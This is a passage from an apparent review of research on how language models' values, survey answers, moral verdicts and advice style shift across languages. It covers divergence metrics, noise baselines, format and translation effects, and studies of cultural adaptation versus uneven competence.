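Suppose a model supports a claim in 70% of its English answers and opposes it in 30%, while in Hindi it supports it in 40% and opposes it in 60%. Researchers often compare such distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each lies from their average. Call the two distributions P and Q, and their average M:

M = ½(P + Q) = (0.55, 0.45)

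The calculation uses another quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer option, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weights it by the first probability, and adds up the results:

D(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the English answers from the average distribution is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.55) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.45) ≈ 0.068. For the Hindi answers it is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.55) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.45) ≈ 0.065. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.067 bits. Its square root, about 0.26, is the Jensen–Shannon distance. With base-2 logarithms, both measures run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

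Moore and colleagues build their measure from the divergence, while *CultureBank* (2024), a collection of cultural knowledge, uses the distance. Using natural logarithms would also change the distance in the example from 0.26 to 0.21. Even papers that use the same formula may choose different questions or process the answers differently. For this reason, *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) warns that its restricted GlobalOpinionQA results are not comparable with those of other evaluations.

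The distance has other limitations:

- It ignores the order of the options. A model that moves from always answering "strongly agree" to always answering "agree" has moved by 1, the same as if it had moved to "strongly disagree".
- It has no direction, so a study also needs the difference in average agreement to show which language is more conservative.
- It depends on the treatment of refusals. If a model supports a claim in 60 of 100 English answers and opposes it in 40, but in Hindi gives 30 supporting answers, 20 opposing ones and 50 refusals, the distance is zero without the refusals and 0.56 with them as a third category.
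- It is almost never exactly zero in practice. Two sets of 20 answers from a model that is evenly split will be about 0.1 apart on average, just by chance.

### Comparing a model with human populations

Durmus and colleagues turned the distance into a similarity score. For each GlobalOpinionQA question, they recorded the probabilities that a model gave to the options and the shares of a country's respondents who chose them. They subtracted the distance between the two from 1 and averaged over all n questions:

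similarity = (1/n) Σ (1 − Jensen–Shannon distance)

If the English and Hindi figures above belonged to a model and a country, the similarity on that question would be 0.74.

When an Anthropic assistant trained mostly on English data was asked questions in English, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages. For instance, when asked in Turkish whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, the model defended free speech, while 57% of respondents in Turkey said the government should be able to prevent such statements.

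A similarity score can mislead when the model is much more certain than a population. Suppose 60% of a country's people support a claim. A model that always supports it agrees with the majority but has a similarity of only 0.51. A model that opposes it 60% of the time disagrees with the majority, yet has a similarity of 0.83 because its answers are divided in roughly the same proportions. Assistants often put nearly all their probability on one option. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, Durmus and colleagues' model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of American, 49% of Turkish and 83% of Russian respondents chose it.

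A model can score reasonably well by giving similar, middling answers for every country. Because their models did this, Sukiennik and colleagues also considered how far a model's answers for a country were from the global average.

Another method is to place the model on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Researchers ask the model the map's survey questions and express each answer as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average. They then add up these scores, using the question weights from the original factor analysis, to get a coordinate on each axis. The result is easy to read, but opposite changes can cancel out. For example, if a model is more accepting of abortion in Hindi than in English but also expresses more national pride, the first change moves it towards the secular end of the traditional–secular axis and the second towards the traditional end, so its position may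 stay the same.

The position also depends on how the researcher asks. Johnson placed two versions of Google's PaLM, with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, on the map in three ways: using single prompts, averaging over sets of paraphrases, and averaging while also correcting for the model's tendency to choose certain answer options. In a 2022 test of LaMDA, another Google model, Johnson had found that answers about family differed depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

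### Flip rates

A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's verdict changes between two languages, two wordings or two orders of the same options. Readers can understand it without any mathematics, and it captures the changes users would notice most.

However, a model's answer can also flip between languages by chance. If the model supports a claim with probability p in both languages, one answer from each will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). For a model that supports the claim 80% of the time, this is 32%, even though its value position is the same in both languages.

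Comparing the most common answer in each language reduces this problem but creates another. If a model's support for a statement goes from 51% in one language to 49% in another, its most common answer flips, although the Jensen–Shannon distance is only 0.02. If support goes from 95% to 55%, the distance is 0.41 but the most common answer stays the same. Studies that report a flip rate therefore also need to report the underlying distributions and the flip rate between repeated runs in the same language.

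### Why drift needs a noise baseline

Suppose researchers write four versions of one statement in English and four in Hindi, and record how often a model agrees with each.

| Wording | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 60% | 50% |

English is 10 points ahead of Hindi on average, but within each language, changing the wording makes a difference of up to 20 points. A study with one wording per language could have used any of 16 pairs of wordings. Eleven of those pairs would put English ahead by 10 to 30 points, four would show no difference, and one would put Hindi ahead by 10 points.

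Averaging over the wordings helps, but the gap is still weak evidence of drift. If language made no difference, the eight percentages could have fallen into any two groups of four. There are 70 ways to divide them, and 20 of these produce a gap of at least 10 points, so a gap this large would appear by chance 29% of the time.

The evidence is stronger if each Hindi wording is a translation of the English one in the same row. Every row then has the same 10-point gap, which suggests that language has an effect in addition to wording. Four rows are still too few, because four differences will all point the same way by chance one time in eight. Each percentage also needs to come from enough runs, because with 20, a model that agrees half the time will often score 40% or 60%.

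Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran this kind of test on the Political Compass. They reworded the statements in English, Spanish and French by having DeepL translate them into German and back. In English, the rewording alone moved the economic scores of four of the five models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, although the team collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions. Some shifts between languages survived the rewording. GPT-3.5 still moved to the right in French, but by 2.6 points instead of 4.8. Its 2.1-point shift to the right in Spanish disappeared. Qwen-2.5, which had shown no economic difference between Spanish and English, now moved 1.5 points to the left in Spanish.

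A second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, also produced differences between languages, but often in different models or directions than the first. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on language, but that no model shows a stable shift for any particular language.

*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares the reasoning of multilingual models, includes a similar baseline. One condition paraphrases the question in English, changing as much of its wording as possible. Researchers can then compare the effect of switching languages with that of rewording the question in English.

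### The case against questionnaires

Besides wording, the answer format can add noise. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that had given the Political Compass to language models, and found that ten had forced the model to choose one of the test's four options, none of which is neutral. When the team gave the test's 62 statements to ten models without forcing a choice, four models, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer. The highest rate of valid answers was 76%, from a small Mistral model. Of the 100 invalid answers the team read, 95 emphasized that the model could not hold an opinion, and 63 presented arguments for both sides.

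Some of the prompts meant to force an answer were extreme, such as a claim that the user would lose their job if the model didn't answer. These prompts worked on some models, but made the Llama 2 models less likely to answer and had almost no effect on GPT-4. If a model takes sides only under pressure, the side it takes is weak evidence of its usual behaviour.

Röttger and colleagues then tried ten minimal rewordings of the instruction with Mistral 7B and a version of GPT-3.5, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23. Both remained on the libertarian left, but each model's most extreme positions were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same chart in 2020.

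In another test, the models wrote a short text, such as a blog post, that had to take a clear stance. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in its own text. No statement changed in the other direction. This suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement, since random instability would have produced changes both ways.

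The problem persisted in the much better models that soon followed those of 2023. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. These changes in format frequently moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation of national averages in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

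They also looked for hidden preferences by having the models rate 600 pairs of job application letters. The two letters in each pair had the same content but expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly affected the results on five of Hofstede's six dimensions. Results on three dimensions changed when the models had to explain their ratings, and results on three changed when they took the role of a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager. The differences between roles may not all be noise, since people in these roles might also judge a letter differently.

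Their last experiment re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. With a four-point scale that had no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some of the 11 countries over others. With a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the format largely created the preference. But GPT-4o may have learned to give the neutral answer to such questions whenever one is available, so the result does not prove that the model has no preference.

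*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, EMNLP 2025) reached a similar conclusion with the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire. Reordering the answer options changed the models' answers, and the models matched human cultures better when they could respond freely. Format clearly affected the answers both here and in a contrasting study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, but the direction of the effect is unclear. In that study, cited by Didenko and colleagues, survey answers became close to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options.

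Repeating a test unchanged does not reveal its flaws. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated a study by Takemoto in which models decided whom a self-driving car should spare. With the same prompt and 50,000 dilemmas, they got nearly identical results for a small Llama 2 model. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. They also found that the original scenarios did not distribute characteristics such as age evenly between the two labels, so a preference for one label could be mistaken for a moral preference.

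### Evidence that models are fairly consistent

Moore and colleagues disagree with the more sceptical conclusions. They used GPT-4 to write questions on controversial and uncontroversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, with paraphrases and translations. This produced about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. They measured inconsistency as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each answer distribution and the one that best represents them all. This value reaches about 0.46 if a model completely reverses its answer.

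Models with at least 34 billion parameters, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, were relatively consistent on all four comparisons, and at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions. Across related questions about one topic, for example, the average inconsistency was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for the people. Llama 3's inconsistency differed widely between topics, however. It was 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, which is close to a complete reversal. The human comparison covers only American topics in English, so it doesn't show whether bilingual people would vary as much between languages as the models did.

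Model size explains part of the disagreement with Röttger and colleagues, whose paraphrase tests used GPT-3.5 and a model with 7 billion parameters. It cannot explain why Khan and colleagues found instability in larger and newer models. Khan and colleagues judge variation against the differences between countries, which are small on many questions, while Moore and colleagues compare it with a complete reversal and with the inconsistency of individual people. An average shift of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 is minor by Moore and colleagues' standard but larger than a typical national difference. A model can therefore have a recognisable position yet vary too much for a researcher to say which country it resembles.

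Comparisons between models may be more stable than their scores. *GYROval* also tested 11 of its 20 models in Russian. Didenko and colleagues report that scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale in some conditions, but the models' rankings stayed more similar than chance would predict across roles, topics, languages and temperatures. The fixed order of the options may have contributed, because a model that always favours the second option will keep its rank in every condition.

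Levy Yeyati and colleagues found much less stability. Four or five of the ten pairs among their five models changed order between English and Spanish or French, about as many as you would expect from two unrelated rankings. Some of these models had nearly equal scores, so their order meant little.

The choice of models can also affect how much drift a study finds. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, who started with 15 models and kept the six that passed their robustness criteria. The political answers of these six differed very little across five Western European languages. Unstable models may well account for much of the drift that other studies report.

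### How much translation explains

If translation caused most of the apparent drift, a new translation should produce different results. Levy Yeyati and colleagues had DeepL translate the English Political Compass into Spanish and French, independently of the official versions. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements were worded differently. The shifts between languages still correlated at 0.94 or higher with the original ones. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few statements, 12 still did not, and they kept their direction.

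They also checked all the statements for changes in meaning before looking at any answers, and marked ten as doubtful. Leaving these out did not reverse any of the robust differences between Spanish and English.

Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, tested translation on a much larger scale. He had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate into Polish about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts that people had labelled for moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. He represented each original and translation as a list of numbers that captures its meaning in either language. The average similarity between an original and its translation was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for unrelated posts.

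He also trained classifiers to detect each moral concern in the English and the Polish posts, and measured how often they ranked a post with that concern above one without it. The results for the two languages typically differed by only one or two percentage points, so translation evidently preserves enough moral content for a program to recognise it.

Survey questions need more precise translation than text meant for a classifier. A classifier can tell that a sentence is about authority even if the translation makes it more forceful, but that change could turn agreement with a survey statement into disagreement. Skórski found that translations sometimes softened the tone or handled slang badly. In a check of about 2,000 posts, 1.5% had serious errors, some of which reversed the meaning. At that rate, a questionnaire with 62 statements would contain about one serious error. Claude Sonnet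 judged its own translations in this check, so it may have missed some mistakes. Polish and English are both European languages with plenty of training text, and translations into smaller languages could be considerably worse.

Even a well-translated question may not measure the same thing everywhere. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Sokolov of the human survey index behind their emancipative scale, which found that only the part on personal choice, covering issues such as abortion, measured the same thing across countries. A model's distance from a population's score on such an index may therefore reflect how people understand the questions as well as what they value.

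### What a study must control

Before researchers claim that a model's values drift between languages, they need at least:

1. two independent translations of each question, or one that speakers of both languages have checked for changes in meaning before seeing the model's answers;
2. several wordings in each language, with each translation paired with its original;
3. answer options in both orders, and a version of the test that allows neutral or free answers;
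4. repeated runs at a temperature above zero, with the question rather than the single answer as the unit of analysis;
5. separate figures for refusals and neutral answers, and a check in every language that the coding is accurate;
6. a difference between languages that is larger than the variation from wording and repeated runs, and that does not depend on a few questions.

A claim that the drift follows the speakers of each language also requires survey data from those speakers, question by question.

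The study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues meets more of these conditions than the others here because it uses new translations, paraphrases, repeated runs and a second questionnaire. But it covers only three European languages, takes only four answers per statement, and forces the models to choose a side on the Political Compass. The researchers acknowledge that even this design cannot fully separate the effects of language and wording.

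## Moral judgments and everyday advice when only the language changes

The tests described so far mostly used survey questions. People more often ask chatbots about a particular situation, such as whether they were wrong to reveal a brother's secret or whether a business plan is any good. In several recent studies, researchers gave models such cases in different languages. Both the verdicts and the tone of the advice changed with the language, and the studies offer some evidence about why.

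One possible cause is cultural adaptation. The model may have learned what Hindi speakers tend to think, and answer in Hindi roughly as they would. If so, its answers should fit local opinion about equally well in every language, and where speakers of two languages disagree, its answers should differ in the same way. Another possible cause, which could also affect the same model, is uneven competence. Most models were trained on far less Hindi than English, so they may make more mistakes in Hindi, even on questions that people everywhere would answer alike.

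### Signs of cultural adaptation

MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes the clearest evidence for adaptation, a study by Lu, Song and Zhang in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE a large set of psychological measures in English and Chinese, and collected 100 answers to each measure in each language. The measures cover social orientation and cognitive style, two traits on which psychologists have found that Americans and Chinese people differ. People with an independent social orientation put their own goals first, while those with an interdependent one give more weight to relationships and group harmony. People with an analytic cognitive style explain events by the traits of a person or object, while those with a holistic one look to the context. If a colleague makes a mistake, an analytic thinker might blame the colleague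 and a holistic thinker the workload.

Both models' answers were more interdependent and more holistic in Chinese than in English. When asked in Chinese, the models were also more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your future". When told to answer in English as a Chinese person, they gave answers similar to those they gave in Chinese. Language may therefore work as a hint about who is speaking, as the mixture picture of pretraining would predict.

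A shift in the expected direction can still be much too large or too small. Psychologists have written about this contrast for decades, so a model could reproduce the textbook account of Chinese culture without matching what Chinese people now believe. A user's language can also be a misleading hint about their culture. Zhang points out that English is widely spoken in Singapore and Malaysia, where people who use a chatbot in English may get answers that reflect mostly American text.

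### Smaller differences than those between people

Vicario and colleagues compared the size of the differences with survey data. They had gpt-4o-mini, a small model of the GPT-4 generation, rate on a scale from 1 to 10 how justifiable 13 actions are, using the official questionnaires of the WVS and its European counterpart. The model answered each item ten times in each language. For countries where people had answered the survey in several languages, the team weighted the model's answers accordingly.

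They measured the distance between two countries as the root mean square of the differences between their average ratings, a and b, on n items:

distance = √( (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

Suppose people in one country rate divorce 8 and euthanasia 6, while people in another rate them 2 and 4. The distance between the countries is √((36 + 4)/2), or about 4.5. If the model's ratings are 7 and 6 in the first country's language and 5 and 5 in the second's, the distance between its answers is only about 1.6. Both differences would be in the right direction but much smaller than the differences between the countries.

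Vicario and colleagues found a selective version of this. They divided countries into those that are WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest. The two groups were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The pattern differed by topic:

- **Cheating on taxes, taking bribes, dodging fares and claiming benefits wrongly.** The model condemned these in nearly every language, and more strictly than people do.
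- **Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex.** Its answers in all languages stayed near the range of WEIRD countries. That would make it more accepting than people in most other countries, although one passage of the paper describes it as more restrictive.
- **Suicide, prostitution and the death penalty.** It found these more acceptable than people outside the WEIRD countries do.
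- **Political violence.** People in nearly every country reject it, but in many languages the model's rating moved to the middle of the scale.

The model's answers therefore hid real disagreement about abortion and created disagreement about political violence, and cultural adaptation explains neither result. Vicario and colleagues suspect that the ratings for political violence depend on how the model interprets the phrase in each language, though this concerns only one item.

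No model could have reproduced all the national differences from language alone. Twelve of the countries and territories, from Mexico to Uruguay, conducted the survey entirely in Spanish, so a model's Spanish answers have to represent all twelve.

People's interpretations of stories also vary more between languages than models' do. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, took one novel from each of 14 countries with different main languages and machine-translated its plot summary into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people from the matching country wrote its moral. The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were similar to the human ones, and human judges preferred them. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and drew on a narrower set of values, even though the models were prompted to respond as a native speaker from the matching country.

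The morals people wrote differed only slightly by culture. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, morals by two people writing in different languages averaged 0.42. Morals by two people writing in the same language averaged 0.011 higher, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the variety was between individuals, so a model that always writes a typical moral loses that variety as well as any cultural difference.

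### Agreement with native speakers

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, compared models with people on specific dilemmas. The current version of the paper covers 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models from 2026. Each model reasoned step by step in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian or Spanish and then gave a verdict. The team drew on four datasets:

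- MoralExceptQA has 148 English scenarios about when breaking a rule is acceptable.
- ETHICS has more than 130,000 English examples in five categories, one of which covers everyday wrongs.
- CMoralEval has Chinese scenarios with judgments by Chinese annotators, of which the team used 6,072 test items.
- UniMoral has scenarios and judgments collected separately from speakers of each of the six languages. The team used 194 per language.

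They machine-translated the first three datasets into the other languages. UniMoral needed no translation, and they used it to compare the answers in each language with the judgments of that language's speakers.

The team scored agreement with the human verdicts by F1. For one verdict, such as "permissible", precision P is the share of the model's uses of it that match the human label, and recall R is the share of the human uses that the model also found. The two combine as

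F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and the weighted score averages the verdicts according to how common each is. A score of 1 means complete agreement. Guessing scores about 0.5 when two verdicts are equally common. The averages over the 13 models are as follows.

| Questions and labels | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMoral, native to each language | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
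| CMoralEval, from Chinese | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| ETHICS, everyday wrongs, from English | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

If models adapted well to each language's speakers, the scores in the first row would be roughly equal, but they fall by more than half between English and Hindi. A model that applied English speakers' values in every language could produce this drop, but it should do equally well on translations of the same English questions. The bottom row shows that scores on those translations fell from 0.93 to 0.69. Cultural disagreement probably accounts for little of that fall, because the questions ask whether an action is clearly wrong. Poorer competence in Hindi is a better explanation, perhaps together with translation errors.

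Farid and colleagues treat the Chinese dataset as further evidence, because models do no better on it in Chinese than in other languages, even though Chinese annotators supplied the labels. But the team had turned each multiple-choice question into a yes-or-no one, and the best average scores are close to chance. Scores that low are weak evidence of whose values a model shares.

The Hindi figure of 0.32 is also hard to interpret because it averages very different results. On the native Hindi dilemmas, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.79 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.70, about as well as they did in English. Gemma4-26B scored 0.13, much worse than guessing. Yet the same model scored 0.93 in Hindi on everyday wrongs, so it can clearly read the language. A score of 0.13 could arise if a model nearly always chose the less popular option, or failed to return its verdict in the format the researchers asked for.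 In one of the paper's examples, a model gave no readable verdict in Hindi. Some of the apparent moral disagreement with Hindi speakers therefore probably comes from errors such as unreadable verdicts.

### Similar reasons for different verdicts

A model could reach different verdicts in Arabic and English because it reasons from different moral principles in each language. To test this, Farid and colleagues analysed explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated how strongly each explanation drew on ten ethical theories.

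Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, had the largest share in five of the six languages, ranging from 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, had the largest share, at 0.38. Appeals to divine command stayed at or below 0.03 in every language. An expert independently rated 40 of the English and Hindi explanations, and these ratings differed from Llama's by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi.

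Farid and colleagues conclude that judgments differ across languages while the reasoning is largely similar. But the prompts may have produced some of this similarity, because several named an ethical theory in every language, and one Hindi prompt described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. The analysis also covers only one model, and the model's written explanations may not describe the computation that led to its verdicts.

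A further test checked whether the annotators' own values helped to predict the models' choices, as they should if models adapted to local values. The people who judged the native dilemmas had also answered the MFQ-2, the questionnaire on moral foundations such as care and authority. Care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any language, and no foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With so few dilemmas per language, though, the analysis could easily have missed a weak link.

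The team then looked for the source of the reasoning in the public training data of OLMo-2-32B, a mainly English model. They used OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. Across 26,382 English answers, about 3.1% of the tokens overlapped with training text, and the averages for other languages ranged from about 2% in Hindi to 4% in Russian. Of the overlapping tokens, 86% were in the step-by-step reasoning and about 1% in the verdict. Verdicts that agreed with people had no more overlap than those that did not.

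This makes it unlikely that OLMo simply copied moral verdicts from the web. But the researchers ran the tool with a limit of 0.05 on the density of matching passages, which may partly explain the low percentage. A model can also absorb an attitude from thousands of differently worded texts without copying any of them, as the experiment with Chinese state media showed.

The matching documents were mostly in the language of the answer. For English answers, they included a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management, a debating site and a pastor's blog. Frequent matches for Chinese answers included sites that sell help with student essays, and those for Hindi answers included career advice in English. The matches show where similar phrases occur, and Farid and colleagues do not claim that any of the pages shaped a judgment. But the matches do show that text in a given language is an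 unreliable sample of its speakers' moral views.

### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it judged the story in English and supported them when it judged it in Chinese. The model may have interpreted the events differently when it read them in Chinese, or it may have interpreted them the same way but judged them differently because it reasoned in Chinese. Most studies cannot distinguish these explanations because they change the language of the story and the language of the reasoning at the same time.

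Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, changed them separately. They used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they acted wrongly, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval into the same form. Nine reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judged each dilemma under all four combinations of languages. The measure was the percentage of dilemmas in which a model blamed the author. Invented figures show how the comparison works:

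| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 40% | 33% |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 42% | 36% |

The effect of the reasoning language is the average difference between the columns, ½(7 + 6) = 6.5 points. The effect of the dilemma's language is the average difference between the rows, ½(2 + 3) = 2.5 points. Both averages use absolute differences.

In the real data, changing the reasoning language moved the blame rate by an average of 7.2 points on the Reddit posts and 6.9 on the Chinese dilemmas. Changing the dilemma's language moved it by an average of 3.5 and 3.3 points. The reasoning language also had about twice the effect when the team repeated the Reddit test with eight of the models, using Google Translate instead of a language model to translate the posts.

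However, switching the reasoning language did not change more individual verdicts than switching the dilemma's language. On the Reddit posts, each switch changed about 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese dilemmas, switching the dilemma's language changed slightly more, 16% compared with 13%. The reasoning language moved the blame rate further because the verdicts it changed mostly went in the same direction. In one comparison of about 13,000 pairs of answers, 19% of verdicts changed with the reasoning language, and 68% of those changes were from blaming the author to excusing them, so the blame rate fell by about 7 points. When the dilemma's language changed, changes to blame and changes to no blame were closer in number.

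It is less certain why reasoning in Chinese made models more lenient. Li and colleagues made the model reason in Chinese by telling it that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which assigns a role as well as a language. They tried to separate the effects of role and language by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the ethical standards they would apply in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by only 12% to 33%, so the role alone probably does not explain the leniency, though the test had only 30 dilemmas.

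The length of the reasoning may also matter. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to come with lenient verdicts. But a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean the models considered the dilemmas less carefully.

A few models also account for much of the average, so "twice as far" is a fair description of the average but not of most models. In the repetition with Google Translate, the reasoning language moved ERNIE's blame rate by 28 points, DeepSeek's by 10 and Nemotron's by 8. For the other five models, the reasoning language and the dilemma's language each had an effect of between 2 and 5 points, and neither effect was consistently larger. ERNIE and DeepSeek were also among the three models that often did not follow the instruction to reason in English about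 a Chinese dilemma. Among the six that usually followed it, the reasoning language had about 1.5 times the effect of the dilemma's language.

Li and colleagues next examined which moral concerns were associated with blame. Five language models scored each dilemma for concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and a regression estimated how much each concern raised or lowered a model's chance of blaming the dilemma's author. The ranking of these concerns barely changed between languages, with an average correlation of 0.88. Changing the language mostly changed how severely the models judged overall. Li and colleagues compare this to a scale that needs recalibrating and expect it to be easier to correct than a change in priorities.

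The shift towards leniency is poor evidence that the models adapt to Chinese opinion. The author is labelled as at fault in half of the Chinese dilemmas, but the 13 models in the wider study blamed the author in only 30% on average. Working in Chinese moved most of them further from the labels. The even split in the labels may partly result from how the team converted the original multiple-choice questions, and no group of Chinese readers judged the Reddit posts for comparison.

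### Warmth and rigour in everyday advice

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines how Claude responds to subjective tasks in real conversations, such as requests for feedback or for advice about a conflict with a friend. The sample contains 309,815 conversations in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, split equally between Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language.

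The researchers started from 3,307 values that earlier work had identified in Claude's responses, and grouped those with similar meanings into 339. Claude itself then labelled each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. This turns a conversation into a row of 339 yes-or-no entries. A statistical technique searched these rows for groups of values that tend to appear together and seldom appear with certain others. Responses marked as warm were often also marked as encouraging, for example, and less often as rigorous or accurate. The result was four axes:

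- deference or caution: accommodating the user's wishes, as against guarding against harm;
- warmth or rigour: encouragement and positive framing, as against accuracy and precision;
- depth or brevity: explaining in detail, as against doing only what the user asked;
- candour or execution: admitting uncertainty and limits, as against producing a polished result.

People who write in Arabic may ask for different things than people who write in English do, so Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic, and the values the user expressed in each conversation. These controls are only as precise as the labels, since two requests with the same label can still differ in seriousness or detail.

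The two axes that varied most between languages were warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to use polite language and humour and to affirm the user's ideas. It leaned furthest towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most candid in Dutch and most focused on execution in Indonesian. It was also most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic.

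These differences could have practical consequences. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is. Someone about to invest their savings would want to know about the plan's flaws whichever language they used.

These axes mostly describe how Claude gives advice. They do not measure whether Claude supports or opposes abortion, for example, so a difference in warmth is not a change in value position on a contested question. Together, the axes capture only 15% of the variation in the labelled values.

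Another problem is that Claude assigned the labels. If it reads ordinary Hindi politeness as special warmth, the results will show a warmer Claude in Hindi even if Hindi speakers notice nothing unusual. Anthropic found that the differences between its three models match the impressions of staff and users, which gives the labels some support. This match does not show that a label means the same thing in Hindi as in Russian, which only readers of each language could check.

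Anthropic does not know why the differences arise. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, some of which call for more warmth than others. The kinds of writing in its training text may also differ between languages, with more professional documents in one than in another, for example. Training Claude to express consistent values may also work better in languages with plenty of data. In that case, Claude would understand Hindi well but behave less as Anthropic intended when speaking it.

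### Adaptation or uneven competence

If uneven competence causes the differences, they should shrink as models get better at their weaker languages. Farid and colleagues found mixed results. On the native Arabic dilemmas, the smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 0.35 and the largest scored 0.90, the same as in English. In the Gemma 4 family, the Arabic score fell from 0.67 in the smallest model to 0.13 in the largest. The largest Qwen3.5 model also scored only 0.34 in Hindi. Size therefore helps in some languages and model families, but developers cannot rely on it to close the gap between languages.

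Uneven competence also does not easily explain changes in a consistent direction. Random mistakes would push verdicts both ways, roughly as happened when Li and colleagues switched the language of the dilemma. Such mistakes would not make a model consistently more interdependent in Chinese, and Claude's rigour in Russian does not look like the result of poor Russian.

Some answers refer openly to local norms. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a couple who had lost their home moved in with the wife's sister, who asked them to stop showering together. The English answer blamed the sister for imposing an unnecessary rule on guests under great stress. The Chinese answer excused her, partly because shared bathing "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture". In another example, a platform administrator deleted all threads about a controversial public figure. The English answer described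 this as possible censorship, while the Chinese answer supported the deletions and noted that social media management in China aims at a "clean cyberspace".

Li and colleagues picked these cases because they show large shifts, so they are weak evidence of how often such shifts happen. The cases also show the model adapting its advice to the wrong people. The shower dilemma comes from an English-language forum and mentions no Chinese family, but the model applied Chinese customs to a household that may not know them, because of the language and role the researchers had given it.

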